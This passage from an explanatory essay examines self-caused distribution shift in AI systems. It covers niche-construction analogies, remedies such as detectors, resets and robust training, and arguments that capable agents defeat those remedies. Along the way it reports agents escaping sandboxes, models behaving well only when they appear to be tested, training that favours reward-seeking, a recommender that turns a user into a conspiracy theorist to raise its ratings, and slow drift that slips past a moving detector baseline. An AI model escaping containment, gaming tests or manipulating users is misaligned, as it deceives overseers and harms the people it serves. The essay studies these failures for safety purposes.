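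Adding and removing options both change the environment, and often the person with the problem makes the change. Someone who arranges for savings to come out of each pay packet is changing their environment to allow for a weakness they know they have. This is counteractive niche construction, so an account of this remedy can hardly leave niche construction out.

The objection is more useful when it concerns what happens after the environment is changed. Insects can't remove the white borders that keep them off solar panels, and turtles can't take the shields off the lights. They can change the result only by evolving, which is slow. People, however, can buy the food they banned from the kitchen, so they may need a commitment that is hard to reverse, such as a legally binding deduction from their pay. A new option can also have its own effects, and Lloyd and colleagues note that it may turn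 out worse than the old one.

Even a remedy that the organism can't undo may need permanent upkeep. Removing predators from an island saves the fearless birds but also removes the selection that might have made them wary. If a ship brings new predators a century later, the birds will be no better prepared.

Short sight illustrates the difference between treating a self-made mismatch and removing its cause. Lloyd and colleagues explain that eyes evolved to develop outdoors, where people look at things over a wide range of distances, whereas many children now spend most of their time indoors looking at nearby objects. Glasses correct the blurred vision but not the conditions that produced it. More time outdoors would restore part of the older environment while the eye is still growing. But people built the classrooms and wrote the timetables that keep children inside, and the pressures that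 led them to do so would remain after a school changed its schedule.

Some mismatches that organisms create for themselves never end. Early photosynthetic bacteria released oxygen, which accumulated in the atmosphere over billions of years. Oxygen interferes with RuBisCO, the enzyme that captures most of the carbon that living things use. Organisms have kept the enzyme but evolved ways to shield it from oxygen and to limit the damage when shielding fails. The shielding is a kind of environment-side remedy inside the organism, and it has worked for a very long time without making the enzyme any better suited to air.

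The remedies in these examples last when the organism can't alter the repaired conditions or when something keeps repairing them. They are most at risk when the organism can change those conditions faster than anyone maintains them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Lewontin's coupled equations also describe a deployed AI system if O stands for its parameters and E for its environment. Retraining changes O in response to E, and the system's outputs change E. *How Individualized Niches Arise* distinguishes three ways an animal can improve its fit: changing its environment, choosing another or adjusting itself. Developers can do similar things for an AI system by clearing its workspace, restricting where people use it or retraining it.

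The comparison is weaker for selection, because developers choose the objective that determines which parameters training favours, and they can change it if they dislike the results. Natural selection has no goal, and nobody can rewrite it. The closest biological equivalent to choosing an objective is breeding, such as the suggestion that conservationists breed more fearful birds. Developers can also save a model or a workspace and restore it exactly, which conservationists cannot do with an island.

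Natural selection is also the reason to expect that the changes animals make to their environment will benefit them. Over many generations, beavers whose dams made their lives worse would have left fewer offspring. Coding agents that train on separate tasks never have to work with their own earlier code during training, so biology gives no reason to expect the changes they make to help them later.

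Population-based training, by contrast, provides this kind of selection, because it can copy learners that score well after improving their own environments. Like hitchhiking, this works only if the learner stays in the environment it has improved. Krueger and colleagues tried to break that connection with context swapping.

Only some of an AI system's effects on its surroundings are niche construction in the evolutionary sense. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* defines the selective niche by whatever determines the relative fitness of competing types. A messy folder affects how well an agent performs today, but it affects selection only if developers use the results to train the agent or to choose between models. Biologists have modeled both kinds of effect. In *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, for instance, one trait creates a resource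 that changes how another develops.

Inheritance is a closer parallel. A new model may start from its predecessor's parameters, as offspring start with their parents' genes, or developers may train it from scratch. Either way, it enters surroundings the old model helped to make, such as the accounts a recommender led people to follow. As with ecological inheritance, the two models needn't be related, since one company's model can learn from text that another company's model generated.

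Odling-Smee and colleagues point out that ecological inheritance disappears if something erases the changes between generations. Erasing the changes may not be enough, because each generation can make them again. A spider's web soon disappears, for example, but every spider builds another. Likewise, a program that resets a workspace overnight removes the errors an agent left there, but an agent that repeats the same mistake every morning will be working among its own errors again by noon.

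Human genes take centuries to respond, while developers can retrain a model within days. The size of a mismatch, however, depends on how quickly the environment changes relative to how quickly the system adapts. If every rate in the burrow example were a thousand times higher, the mismatch would still settle at 0.2 degrees, only sooner. Weekly updates may be enough to keep up with changing laws and customs, but a coding agent can fill a project with faulty code in an afternoon, before anyone retrains it.

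AI systems can also keep their conditions familiar, as earthworms do. A warehouse robot that puts fallen boxes back on the shelf keeps the aisles like those it trained in, so its own actions provide part of an environment-side remedy. The developers may come to depend on this tidying without noticing. The robot rarely meets a blocked aisle, so they collect little data on how it would handle one.

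A change that improves a system's fit with its environment can also harm the people who make up that environment. Laland and Brown accept that human niche construction often benefits people at the expense of other species, as when logging destroys the forest where golden lion tamarins live. Similarly, a recommender that makes its readers more predictable has reduced its own mismatch at their expense. The radiotherapy clinic's model did the same at the expense of patients, whose loss of treatment made its low forecasts come true.

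## Environment-side remedies tested against self-caused shift

An AI system can often change the conditions its developers chose for it. How much this matters for a remedy depends on what the remedy assumes about the system's influence. For example, retraining is guaranteed to settle only if that influence is weak and smooth.

### Restricting use to familiar conditions

The makers of an autonomous vehicle define its operational design domain with limits such as the heaviest rain or the strongest wind it can handle. They write a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe within those limits. Hodge and colleagues point out that the argument no longer holds once the vehicle leaves the domain, so something has to detect when it leaves.

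A system restricted to its domain can still meet inputs it handles badly. Suppose a car for the European market has a model that reads traffic signs. Restricting the car to Europe helps it avoid Chinese signs, but the model may still misread a rare European sign because the training images included too few examples of it. It may also have failed to learn some other European sign because its developers tuned it for the best overall score.

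An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that look unlike the training data. A simple kind uses the model's own confidence. If a classifier gives even its top answer a low probability, the input may be unfamiliar. Another kind is a separate program that measures how far a new input is from the training data, which takes more computation but depends less on the model it checks. After an alarm, the system can hand control to a person or take a safe action such as stopping.

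Stopping is also an action, so false alarms can cause shift. Suppose 1% of a car's camera images are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of every 10,000 images, it flags 95 correctly and 495 wrongly. If the car braked at every flagged image, the drivers behind it would soon drive differently.

A system's own actions can also take it outside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that finds a bridge closed and takes a tunnel under the river instead. Developers can prevent this by barring the car from roads outside the domain, if they can mark the boundary on a map.

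A system that changes conditions inside the boundary is harder to deal with. If a car stops so reliably that pedestrians become bolder, it is still driving on the same streets in the same weather. Each camera image may look familiar, so a detector that checks images one at a time could miss the change. Hodge and colleagues describe another kind of monitor, for reinforcement learning, that checks whether observed behaviour is consistent with what the system learned. This kind is more likely to detect that pedestrians now respond differently.

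A detector can miss slow changes if its baseline moves with them. Suppose a detector flags any value more than three standard deviations from the baseline average, which is normally 0.27% of inputs. The system's actions then raise the inputs' average by a tenth of a standard deviation each week. If the baseline stays fixed, the detector flags half of all inputs by week 30. If developers recalculate the baseline every week from the previous week's data, it flags only about 0.28% of inputs, however far the average moves.

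Developers have good reason to update the baseline, because otherwise every change of season could set off alarms. They could also keep the original baseline and compare new data with both.

If a system's outputs become training labels, its mistakes can also weaken its detector. Hodge and colleagues cite a test of 20 detection algorithms in which unreliable labels clearly reduced performance. Many of the algorithms could not tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

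### Resetting and isolating the surroundings

A reset returns an environment to a saved state, which limits how long a system's effects can build up. It works if the saved state covers everything the system has changed that will affect the system later.

Developers rely heavily on resets in training. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes how a thousand agents can attempt the same coding task at once, each in an identical copy of the software, so every attempt starts from the same conditions and none affects the others. Developers can't do this with a live shopping site, which would detect the agents and block them. They can build imitations of popular websites and applications, but that takes a lot of work. Resets are therefore easiest where developers control the whole environment and hardest where a system's actions affect other people.

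Agents in the SWE-Milestone benchmark did much better with a clean copy of the code than with their own earlier work. But the clean copy included the human developers' finished work on the earlier tasks. An ordinary reset would delete the agent's earlier features, which the next task might need, along with its mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes 20 changes in a day, 18 useful and two faulty. Resetting the workspace overnight removes all 20. Undoing only the faulty changes would keep the useful work, but someone has to find them first, and some of the useful changes may depend on them.

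More frequent resets leave less time for faults to build up, but also less time to work between resets. If an agent adds two faults an hour and the workspace resets every eight hours, the workspace contains eight faults on average. Hourly resets reduce the average to one, but then the agent can't finish a task that takes longer than an hour unless it saves its progress outside the workspace. The saved work may carry faults back into the clean workspace.

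Resets can also erase what an agent has learned about its job. The essay repeats a common view that new employees take six months or more to become productive, and it argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. An agent that loses its memory every night has to relearn its users' preferences. Clearing only the memory can be worse, since agents did badly when their record no longer matched their workspace.

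A reset usually cannot erase other people's memories, recall sent messages or reverse completed payments. Developers can try to prevent such effects by isolating the system, for instance in a sandbox that limits what it can reach. Isolation sometimes fails. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that both companies have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Resetting a sandbox does not undo an agent's effects outside it.

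### Widening the training conditions

Developers can also prepare a system for a range of conditions in advance. Distributionally robust optimization does this by training against the worst distribution in a set. If P is the distribution of the training data, the method picks the parameters θ that minimise

max over Q of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from Q and d(Q, P) ≤ ρ.

Here d measures how much two distributions differ, and ρ sets the size of the set.

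Suppose 80% of a model's users are in group A and 20% are in group B. One model has an average loss of 0.1 on group A and 0.5 on group B, and another has 0.2 on both. Ordinary training selects the first because its overall loss is lower, 0.18 against 0.20. If the set includes distributions in which group B makes up as much as 40% of users, robust training selects the second because its worst-case loss is 0.20, against 0.26 for the first.

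This protection doesn't depend on what causes the shift. The worst-case figure holds even if the model itself drives away group A users, as long as group B stays at or below 40% and nothing else changes. But developers have to choose ρ before they know how much deployment will shift the data.

Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combined this method with performative prediction. After each deployment, developers redraw the set around the new data and retrain against the worst case. Peet-Pare and colleagues proved that this converges to a stable model if

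ωε < γ/β,

where ε is still the sensitivity, and β and γ now describe the smoothness and curvature of the worst-case loss. The new factor, ω, limits how far the worst-case distribution moves for each unit that the ordinary one moves. If ω is 3 and εβ/γ is 0.5, the robust ratio is 1.5, so the guarantee fails even though ordinary retraining with the same β and γ would converge.

In practice, robust retraining was about as stable as ordinary retraining. Peet-Pare and colleagues tested both methods on the simulated bank whose applicants alter their features to look less risky. Both settled at ε = 0.01, and robust retraining also settled at ε = 1. At ε = 10 both kept moving within a small range, and at ε = 100 neither settled.

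A second simulation shows that robust retraining can lower accuracy on the larger group. Of the simulated people, 80% came from group A and 20% from group B, and no single linear classifier could fit both groups well. With ε = 0.01, ordinary retraining ended with an accuracy of 89.3% on group A and 54.0% on group B. Robust retraining ended with 68.7% on group A and 67.0% on group B.

The robust model treated the groups more equally, as Peet-Pare and colleagues intended, but it was less accurate overall. On these figures, a population shift would make it the more accurate model only if group B grew from 20% to more than about 61% of the total.

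#### Varied environments for agents

Developers widen an agent's training conditions by adding more kinds of task and environment. This helped Singh and colleagues' small coding model cope with altered environments, though it still failed on most of them. Developers also cannot easily predict what an agent will learn from a given mix. Brown and Young (2026) note in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that agents often pursue unintended goals in new environments, and that researchers have no principled way to predict this from the agents' training.

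Developers can't cover every situation by adding environments, and existing ones may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A model can then learn to behave well in what looks like a test without learning to behave well elsewhere. Artificial tests are still somewhat informative, since OpenAI found that models that scored better on one such test also tended to behave better in real use.

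More varied training may also have the side effect of favouring strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts this side effect if the amount of computation stays the same.

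A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose developers split a million training attempts evenly across their environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be practiced at most 100,000 times if there are ten environments, and at most 100 times if there are 10,000. A strategy that works everywhere can be practiced in all million attempts in both cases. This assumes that rewarding the strategy in one environment makes the model more likely to use it in the others.

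*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start of training, it can still become dominant if the environments are varied enough.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests part of this reasoning using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and relative success. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and polite answers receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.4. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, 60% will be polite after one round, even if politeness didn't cause the higher reward.

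In one of the paper's experiments, reward depended on the hidden quality of each answer, and the experimenters controlled the correlation between a trait and that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation predicted. Training couldn't make the trait more common if no answers had it to begin with. These results support the general mechanism but do not test whether varied environments favour reward-seeking.

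The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found more reward-seeking in later versions of OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat their experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both studies compared models at different stages of training, so they can't show what varying the number of environments would do.

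If the prediction is right, varied training could help a model handle external shift but make some self-caused shift more likely. A model that seeks reward in every environment would have an incentive to change its surroundings whenever doing so raised its reward.

### Planning for the response

Developers can also measure how others respond to a system and adjust for those responses. *Who Moved My Distribution?* does this for a robot whose safety margin changes how nearby robots move.

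Conformal prediction sets the margin by using past errors to put a limit on future ones. Engineers record K runs and note the largest prediction error in each. If they accept that a proportion m of runs will exceed the margin, they set it to the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − m)⌉th smallest of these errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 250 runs and m = 15%, that is the 214th smallest.

A new run then has at least an 85% chance of staying within the margin, averaged over the sets of runs the engineers might have recorded. There is a 99% chance that the set they did record gives a figure of at least about 80%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, but the new run must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Using the margin breaks that condition, because the other robots move differently in response.

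The paper's remedy is to repeat the calculation:

1. Run the robot with the current margin, which is zero at first.
2. Record how the robots move and calculate a new margin from those runs.
3. Move the margin part of the way towards the new value.
4. Repeat until the margin hardly changes.

This converges for much the same reason that retraining does. One constant limits how far the distribution of movements shifts per unit change in the margin, and another limits how far the calculated margin shifts per unit change in the distribution. If the product of these constants is less than 1, the process approaches a single stable point, where the margin is right for the behaviour it produces and the guarantee holds again. The condition can fail if a small change in the margin makes another robot switch from going first to giving way.

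The table shows results from simulations with two robots, only one of which used a margin, and with three robots, all of which did. A miss means that another robot's position fell outside the predicted region. The target was at most 15% misses with two robots and 10% with three.

| Method | Two robots: collisions | Misses | Successful runs | Three robots: collisions | Misses | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
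| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Margin calculated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calculation | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calculation, with retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two robots, a margin calculated only once was too wide, so the robot took long detours and sometimes got stuck. With three robots, the same method produced margins that were much too narrow. Engineers therefore can't allow for self-caused shift just by widening every margin a bit.

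Repeating the calculation was not always enough. With three robots, it reduced misses from 40.4% to 11.0%, just above the target, but did not increase the share of successful runs. The best results came from also retraining the program that predicts the other robots' movements.

The three-robot margins also did not settle. They had nearly stopped changing after four rounds, but in later rounds they began to swing again, especially when each round moved them most of the way to the new value.

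An example shows why smaller steps can help. Suppose every extra metre of margin reduces the next calculated margin by 1.5 metres. If the robot adopts each new margin in full, its distance from the stable point grows by half every round, on alternating sides. If it moves only halfway each time, the distance shrinks to a quarter of its previous value every round.

Another difficulty is that the robots have to try each margin to find out how the others will respond. In one two-robot simulation, 42.5% of the initial runs, which had no margin, ended in a collision. The rate fell to zero in the next round, then rose to 6.5% in the one after. Engineers could hardly accept such collisions on a public road. They could calculate the margin in simulation first, but it might not suit real drivers.

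### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to address some self-caused shift. This requirement covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, that keep learning after they go on the market. Developers must design these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops.

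The article does not require a particular method. If a hiring program learns only from the applicants it has let through, its developers could correct the data in much the same way as the policing records.

The duty doesn't cover all self-caused shift. For example, it leaves out a hospital risk score with fixed parameters, because the score does not keep learning. It is less clear how the duty applies when developers retrain a model privately and then release it as a new version.

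Most of the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 15, were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. For systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules were due to apply a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to Bloomberg, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December 2026 against Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents' escapes. The Act exempts some research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

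## The argument that capable agents defeat environment-side remedies

The general argument against environment-side remedies is that they will stop working once AI systems are capable enough. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An environment-side remedy works only while conditions match the ones its designers planned for.
2. The system's own actions change those conditions.
3. The more capable the system, the larger the change.
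4. Designers can't foresee the change or keep track of it.
5. If a system is capable enough, the remedy therefore fails.

Different writers have defended different parts of this argument, usually to support a different conclusion. Trivedi and colleagues give the fullest recent defence of the second, third and fourth premises, but they conclude that a superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative if developers build it as though the world would not respond to it. Großmann defends the second and fourth premises to show that aligning AI systems with human values would not be enough to make society safe. The "context disaster", an older idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is relevant to the first and third premises.

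### Whether conditions have to match

*Context disaster*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates the first premise with two barrels. Random draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, but none about draws from a different one. Similarly, tests of a weak AI system guarantee nothing about how it will behave when it is stronger or less confined.

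A remedy can still work without its guarantee, though. Arbital adds that draws from one barrel can still tell us about another if the two are similar. Most remedies also cover a range of conditions. Robust training allows for every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, and retraining can keep up with changing conditions if they respond weakly enough to each new model (ε < γ/β). A more accurate premise is that every remedy has limits. The system then has to push conditions past those limits for the remedy to fail.

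Trivedi and colleagues make the stronger claim that an evaluation's results will differ from real performance, however much developers broaden its conditions, unless it accounts for how others respond to the system. But a broad enough evaluation may happen to include the conditions those responses create, as when a self-driving car has already trained among bold pedestrians.

Tests are weaker evidence if the system knows what the testers hope to see. John Danaher described an objection to fears of AI catastrophe, that developers could test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it. Yudkowsky replies in *context disaster*, a version of the entry on the Alignment Forum. Suppose someone offers you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Asking that person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show whether they were honest,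 because a con man would hand them over too. A system that acted like the con man could behave well inside its permitted domain and badly outside it, even if its surroundings never changed.

### How a system changes its conditions

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the second premise with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI systems learn to secure more seats for their users by making phantom restaurant bookings. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. Tables sit empty in restaurants that are officially full, and hundreds of people can't get a meal, although every system has carried out its task flawlessly.

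They call the general phenomenon endogenous non-stationarity. A learning problem has this property if deploying a policy π leads other actors to adapt in ways that change either the world's responses P or the reward R:

P_π(s'|s, a) ≠ P(s'|s, a) or R_π(s, a) ≠ R(s, a).

The definition is narrower than that of auto-induced shift because it excludes changes that involve no adaptation by others, such as a robot dropping a box in its own path.

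The train-test-deploy gap measures the effect on performance:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

J_train is the total reward the policy would earn if the world kept behaving as it did in the historical data, and J_deploy is the total reward it earns once others have responded. The gap, J_train − J_deploy, is negative if their responses help the system.

A system can cause such changes even if its objective is exactly right. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on the time and money it takes to deal with them. AI could make comments, applications and filings so quick and cheap to produce that they overwhelm offices set up for the number people can write themselves. Each filing might be proper, but if the office changed its procedures in response, the agents that write the filings would face a new task.

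The second premise isn't true of every system. A program that transcribes an archive of old letters has almost no effect on the letters it will read next. Trivedi and colleagues expect current methods to remain effective in narrow domains, and their argument is about settings where people and institutions react to the system. Even in those settings, a change defeats a remedy only if it affects something the remedy depends on.

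### Whether the change grows with capability

Without the third premise, a remedy that works for today's systems might work equally well for later ones. Trivedi and colleagues support it with what they call the self-undermining property. A policy with parameters θ has this property if

∇J_train(π_θ) · ∇J_deploy(π_θ) < 0.

The gradient ∇J is the direction of change in the parameters that raises J fastest. If the product is negative, a small step in the direction that most improves performance on historical data makes the deployed system worse.

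This claim is stronger than the claim that the gap grows. If an update raises J_train from 100 to 120 and J_deploy from 80 to 90, the gap grows from 20 to 30, but the system still works better than before.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that a policy undermines itself if other actors respond to it in their own interest and their responses hurt it more than the update directly helps it. They also assume the responses vary smoothly with the policy.

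Suppose a hiring program gives more weight to a keyword, which would raise its accuracy by 2 points if applicants did not react. Unqualified applicants then start adding the keyword to their CVs, and accuracy falls by half a point for every 1% of them who do. Overall, accuracy still rises by one point if 2% of them add the keyword, but it falls by one point if 6% do.

The proof doesn't show that more capable systems are more likely to undermine themselves. Capability does not appear in it, and it measures how aggressively a policy exploits a pattern by how strongly others respond. The link to capability rests on an informal argument that the more a system gains from a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour. This is plausible when the system gains at their expense, as with phantom bookings. When both sides gain, people may adapt in ways that help, such as learning to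 ask an AI tutor clearer questions.

Some of the evidence fits the definition poorly. Trivedi and colleagues report that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and they count this as a sign of the self-undermining property. This may well harm the users, but the definition requires that the directions get worse, and they don't. Trivedi and colleagues also cite a finding that automatic text suggestions make people's writing less varied, which should, if anything, make the next word easier to predict.

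Yudkowsky instead links capability to harm through the options a system has. In Arbital's notation, V is what people value and U is what the AI pursues, with V = 0 if nobody ever runs the AI. In a context disaster of this kind, the policy with the highest U in a narrow set of options has a positive V, but the policy with the highest U in a wider set has a negative V.

The entry's example is an AI that tries to make people smile. Doing its job well would produce 10 smiles an hour, and giving people heroin would produce 100. The AI is helpful as long as it can only do its job, but once it can obtain heroin, giving people the drug serves the same objective better. If its programmers forbid heroin, it may find a similar option that they have not thought of.

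The surroundings need not change in this example. The AI had the wrong goal from the beginning, and its lack of options hid that, so the example is not a mismatch. It does support a weaker form of the third premise, which is that a more capable system has more ways to change its surroundings.

### Two equally able agents

An agent's power to change conditions, its tendency to use that power, and its ability to cope with the result are three different things. Power depends on more than ability. An agent that can only read files can't reorganise them, however clever it is, and Hardt and colleagues found that a firm has less power over its users when they have alternatives. The tendency to cause change depends on training and incentives. In Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, population-based training increased distributional shift only among recommenders with accuracy above about 60%.

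Suppose two equally able agents manage the records of identical warehouses. Each could change any of 1,000 features of the records, such as file formats and product codes. Each can work reliably as long as no more than 50 features differ from those in its tests.

One agent, the keeper, follows the existing conventions and reverses changes that people make by accident, which is a form of counteractive niche construction. After a year, 10 features of its warehouse differ from those in the tests. The other agent, the remaker, redesigns whatever slows it down. After a year, 300 features of its warehouse differ, 250 more than it can handle. The developers' tests still apply to the keeper but not to the remaker, though the two agents are equally capable.

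Now suppose that both agents become more capable. The keeper gets better at preserving the records, so perhaps only 5 features differ after a year. The remaker changes 600. If it can now cope with 100 unfamiliar features, it faces 500 too many, twice as many as before, but if it can cope with 700, it has no problem. The third premise is therefore true only of some systems, and even for those, the harm depends on whether the changes they cause grow faster than their ability to handle them.

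The evidence on how well capable agents cope with distributional shift is mixed. In one simple task, self-conditioning disappeared when models were trained to reason, but the strongest agent tested on the SWE-Shift benchmark still did much worse when its project changed partway through.

A remedy can also fail while the system copes well. If the remaker works perfectly in the warehouse it has redesigned, the agent may be safe, but the developers no longer have evidence that it is, because their tests describe the old warehouse. The keeper isn't necessarily the better agent either. If the company wants new procedures, an agent that keeps restoring the old ones is a nuisance and possibly a danger.

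### Foreseeing the change and keeping track of it

The fourth premise combines a claim about foresight with a claim about tracking. Trivedi and colleagues concentrate on foresight and describe three limits to it:

- *Novelty.* No historical data can show how the world responds to a kind of system that has never existed.
- *Reflexivity.* People who know that a system is predicting their behaviour may change it in response.
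- *Combinatorial explosion.* There are too many combinations of responses to model. If 20 actors can each respond in three ways, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

Developers can partly get around the first limit with a small trial, although it won't show how a whole society would respond. The third limit matters less when only totals are important. For example, a city can plan for heavier traffic without knowing which route each driver will take.

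Reflexivity, where a prediction affects the outcome it predicts, is a much older worry. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts how Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered this argument in 1954 by proving that some forecasts influence events and still match them on average. They did not show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

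Perdomo gives a method for finding such forecasts. Let p be a forecast, y the outcome and x what the forecaster knows about the case. A test c(x, p) gives weight to certain cases, such as forecasts of about 70% for patients over sixty. The forecasts pass if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero for every test in a chosen set. With good algorithms, a hundred times as many cases reduces the guaranteed limit on the error to a tenth of its size. This holds even if outcomes jump as the forecast changes.

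This works even for the earlier example of an event that happens only if its forecast is below 50%. Suppose the forecaster picks 49.9% or 50.1% at random. The event then happens half the time, so any test too coarse to separate the two forecasts finds nothing wrong. A finer test would show that the event always happens after a forecast of 49.9% and never after one of 50.1%.

The result offers only limited reassurance about remedies. It covers predictions that change outcomes, such as predictions of a patient's risk of heart disease, but not those that change the mix of cases or their features. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass every such test and still have the highest possible performative risk. This resembles the coin example, in which forecasts became accurate only because retraining had made the coin fair. Because the method learns from data collected after deployment, it helps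 designers track a system's effects more than foresee them.

Designers can sometimes learn about those effects from existing records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) identifies when ordinary data reveal how predictions affect outcomes and when they do not. It recommends that organisations record their predictions. If a bank records who defaulted but not the risk scores that determined their interest rates, nobody can later work out whether the scores contributed to the defaults.

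Großmann likewise recommends continuous monitoring instead of one-time certification, but also collects results on the limits of monitoring. One is a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether an action will cause harm. Großmann acknowledges that such worst-case results leave room for success in restricted settings. For many remedies, the bigger problem may be that a system changes its surroundings faster than developers can review the changes.

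Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more capable system could predict everyone's responses itself. If the others are also modelling the system, it has to model their model of it, and so on. It has to stop somewhere, and from then on it treats the others as fixed. They point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts. But a remedy may need much less, such as a week's warning before conditions leave the range it covers.

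They add that steering people without their participation would be unacceptable even with perfect foresight. Predicting behaviour on that scale would require intrusive surveillance, and people need ways to challenge important decisions. This objection mainly concerns what developers might do with predictions. It is relevant to the effectiveness of remedies only if people who reject a system's decisions start to resist or avoid the system, which would change its conditions again.

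Trivedi and colleagues also answer five objections to their wider thesis.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| One well-aligned system is easier to make safe than many interacting ones. | It will still have to work among people, institutions and other programs. |
| Competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. | That takes repeated dealings between identifiable parties, and AI systems often act anonymously. |
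| AI has not caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. | Smaller failures have occurred, and a large one may be too costly to reverse once it is obvious. |
| Developers can train AI systems to cooperate. | They train on fixed feedback, but people behave differently once the system is in use. |
| Existing laws and institutions are enough. | A capable system could find gaps in the rules faster than regulators close them. |

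Rules about where and how people may use a system are environment-side remedies, so the last reply is a version of the general argument, with regulators in place of designers.

The premises support the narrower conclusion that a remedy is likely to fail if the system changes something the remedy depends on, and does so faster than the system can adapt and developers can respond. Greater capability makes this possible for more systems, but it can also help systems adapt and help developers with monitoring.

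### Objectives that the system can influence

If environment-side remedies are unreliable, developers might turn to objective-side remedies. But when an objective comes from people's judgements, a system can change the objective by influencing those people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a model in which a person's rating of an action depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

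In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The table gives his rating of each action, using numbers from a mathematically identical example in the same paper.

| | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
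|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Suppose the objective is to maximise the total of Bob's ratings, each given at the time of the action. Over n steps, doing nothing scores 10n. Showing conspiracy theories every time scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of 100n − 200. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but showing conspiracy theories scores higher over three, by 100 to 30, and over ten, by 800 to 100. Over these longer periods, the recommender gets a higher total by turning Bob into someone he did not want to become.

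Changing the objective helps in some ways but creates other problems:

- *Bob's final opinion.* If he rates everything at the end, influencing him pays even over a single step, by 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this with training language models on people's preferences between finished answers, since the answers may already have influenced the raters.
- *Bob's initial opinion.* The recommender now leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers collected his ratings, it would keep him one, and would draw him back if he lost interest.
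- *The opinions Bob would have had without the system.* This protects Bob here, but it gives up on helping people improve beyond where they would have ended up anyway.
- *The opinions of every possible Bob.* The system may do only what both versions of him consider at least as good as inaction. In this case, that means doing nothing.

Making the recommender short-sighted would also protect Bob, because the first step carries a penalty of 100. But short-sightedness would not prevent clickbait, which raises ratings immediately and destroys trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either lead to undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Their examples are very small and invented, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often.

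The numbers come from an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is exercising she is glad that it did. Her ratings match Bob's exactly, so no rule that uses only these numbers can satisfy someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since it may be paternalistic. Either way, somebody has to decide which version of a person should count.

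### Whether the two kinds of remedy come apart

If the developers notice that Bob has changed and retrain the recommender's model of his preferences on his latest ratings, they replace the data but keep the procedure, as in an environment-side remedy. The new data also change the recommender's objective, as in an objective-side remedy. Bob is both part of the recommender's environment and the source of its objective, so when the recommender changes him, it changes both.

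The two kinds of remedy are easier to separate when the objective doesn't depend on anyone the system can influence. A coding agent that has to pass a fixed set of tests may make a mess of its workspace, but it can't change what counts as passing unless it can edit the tests. Developers can therefore clean up the workspace and rewrite the tests independently.

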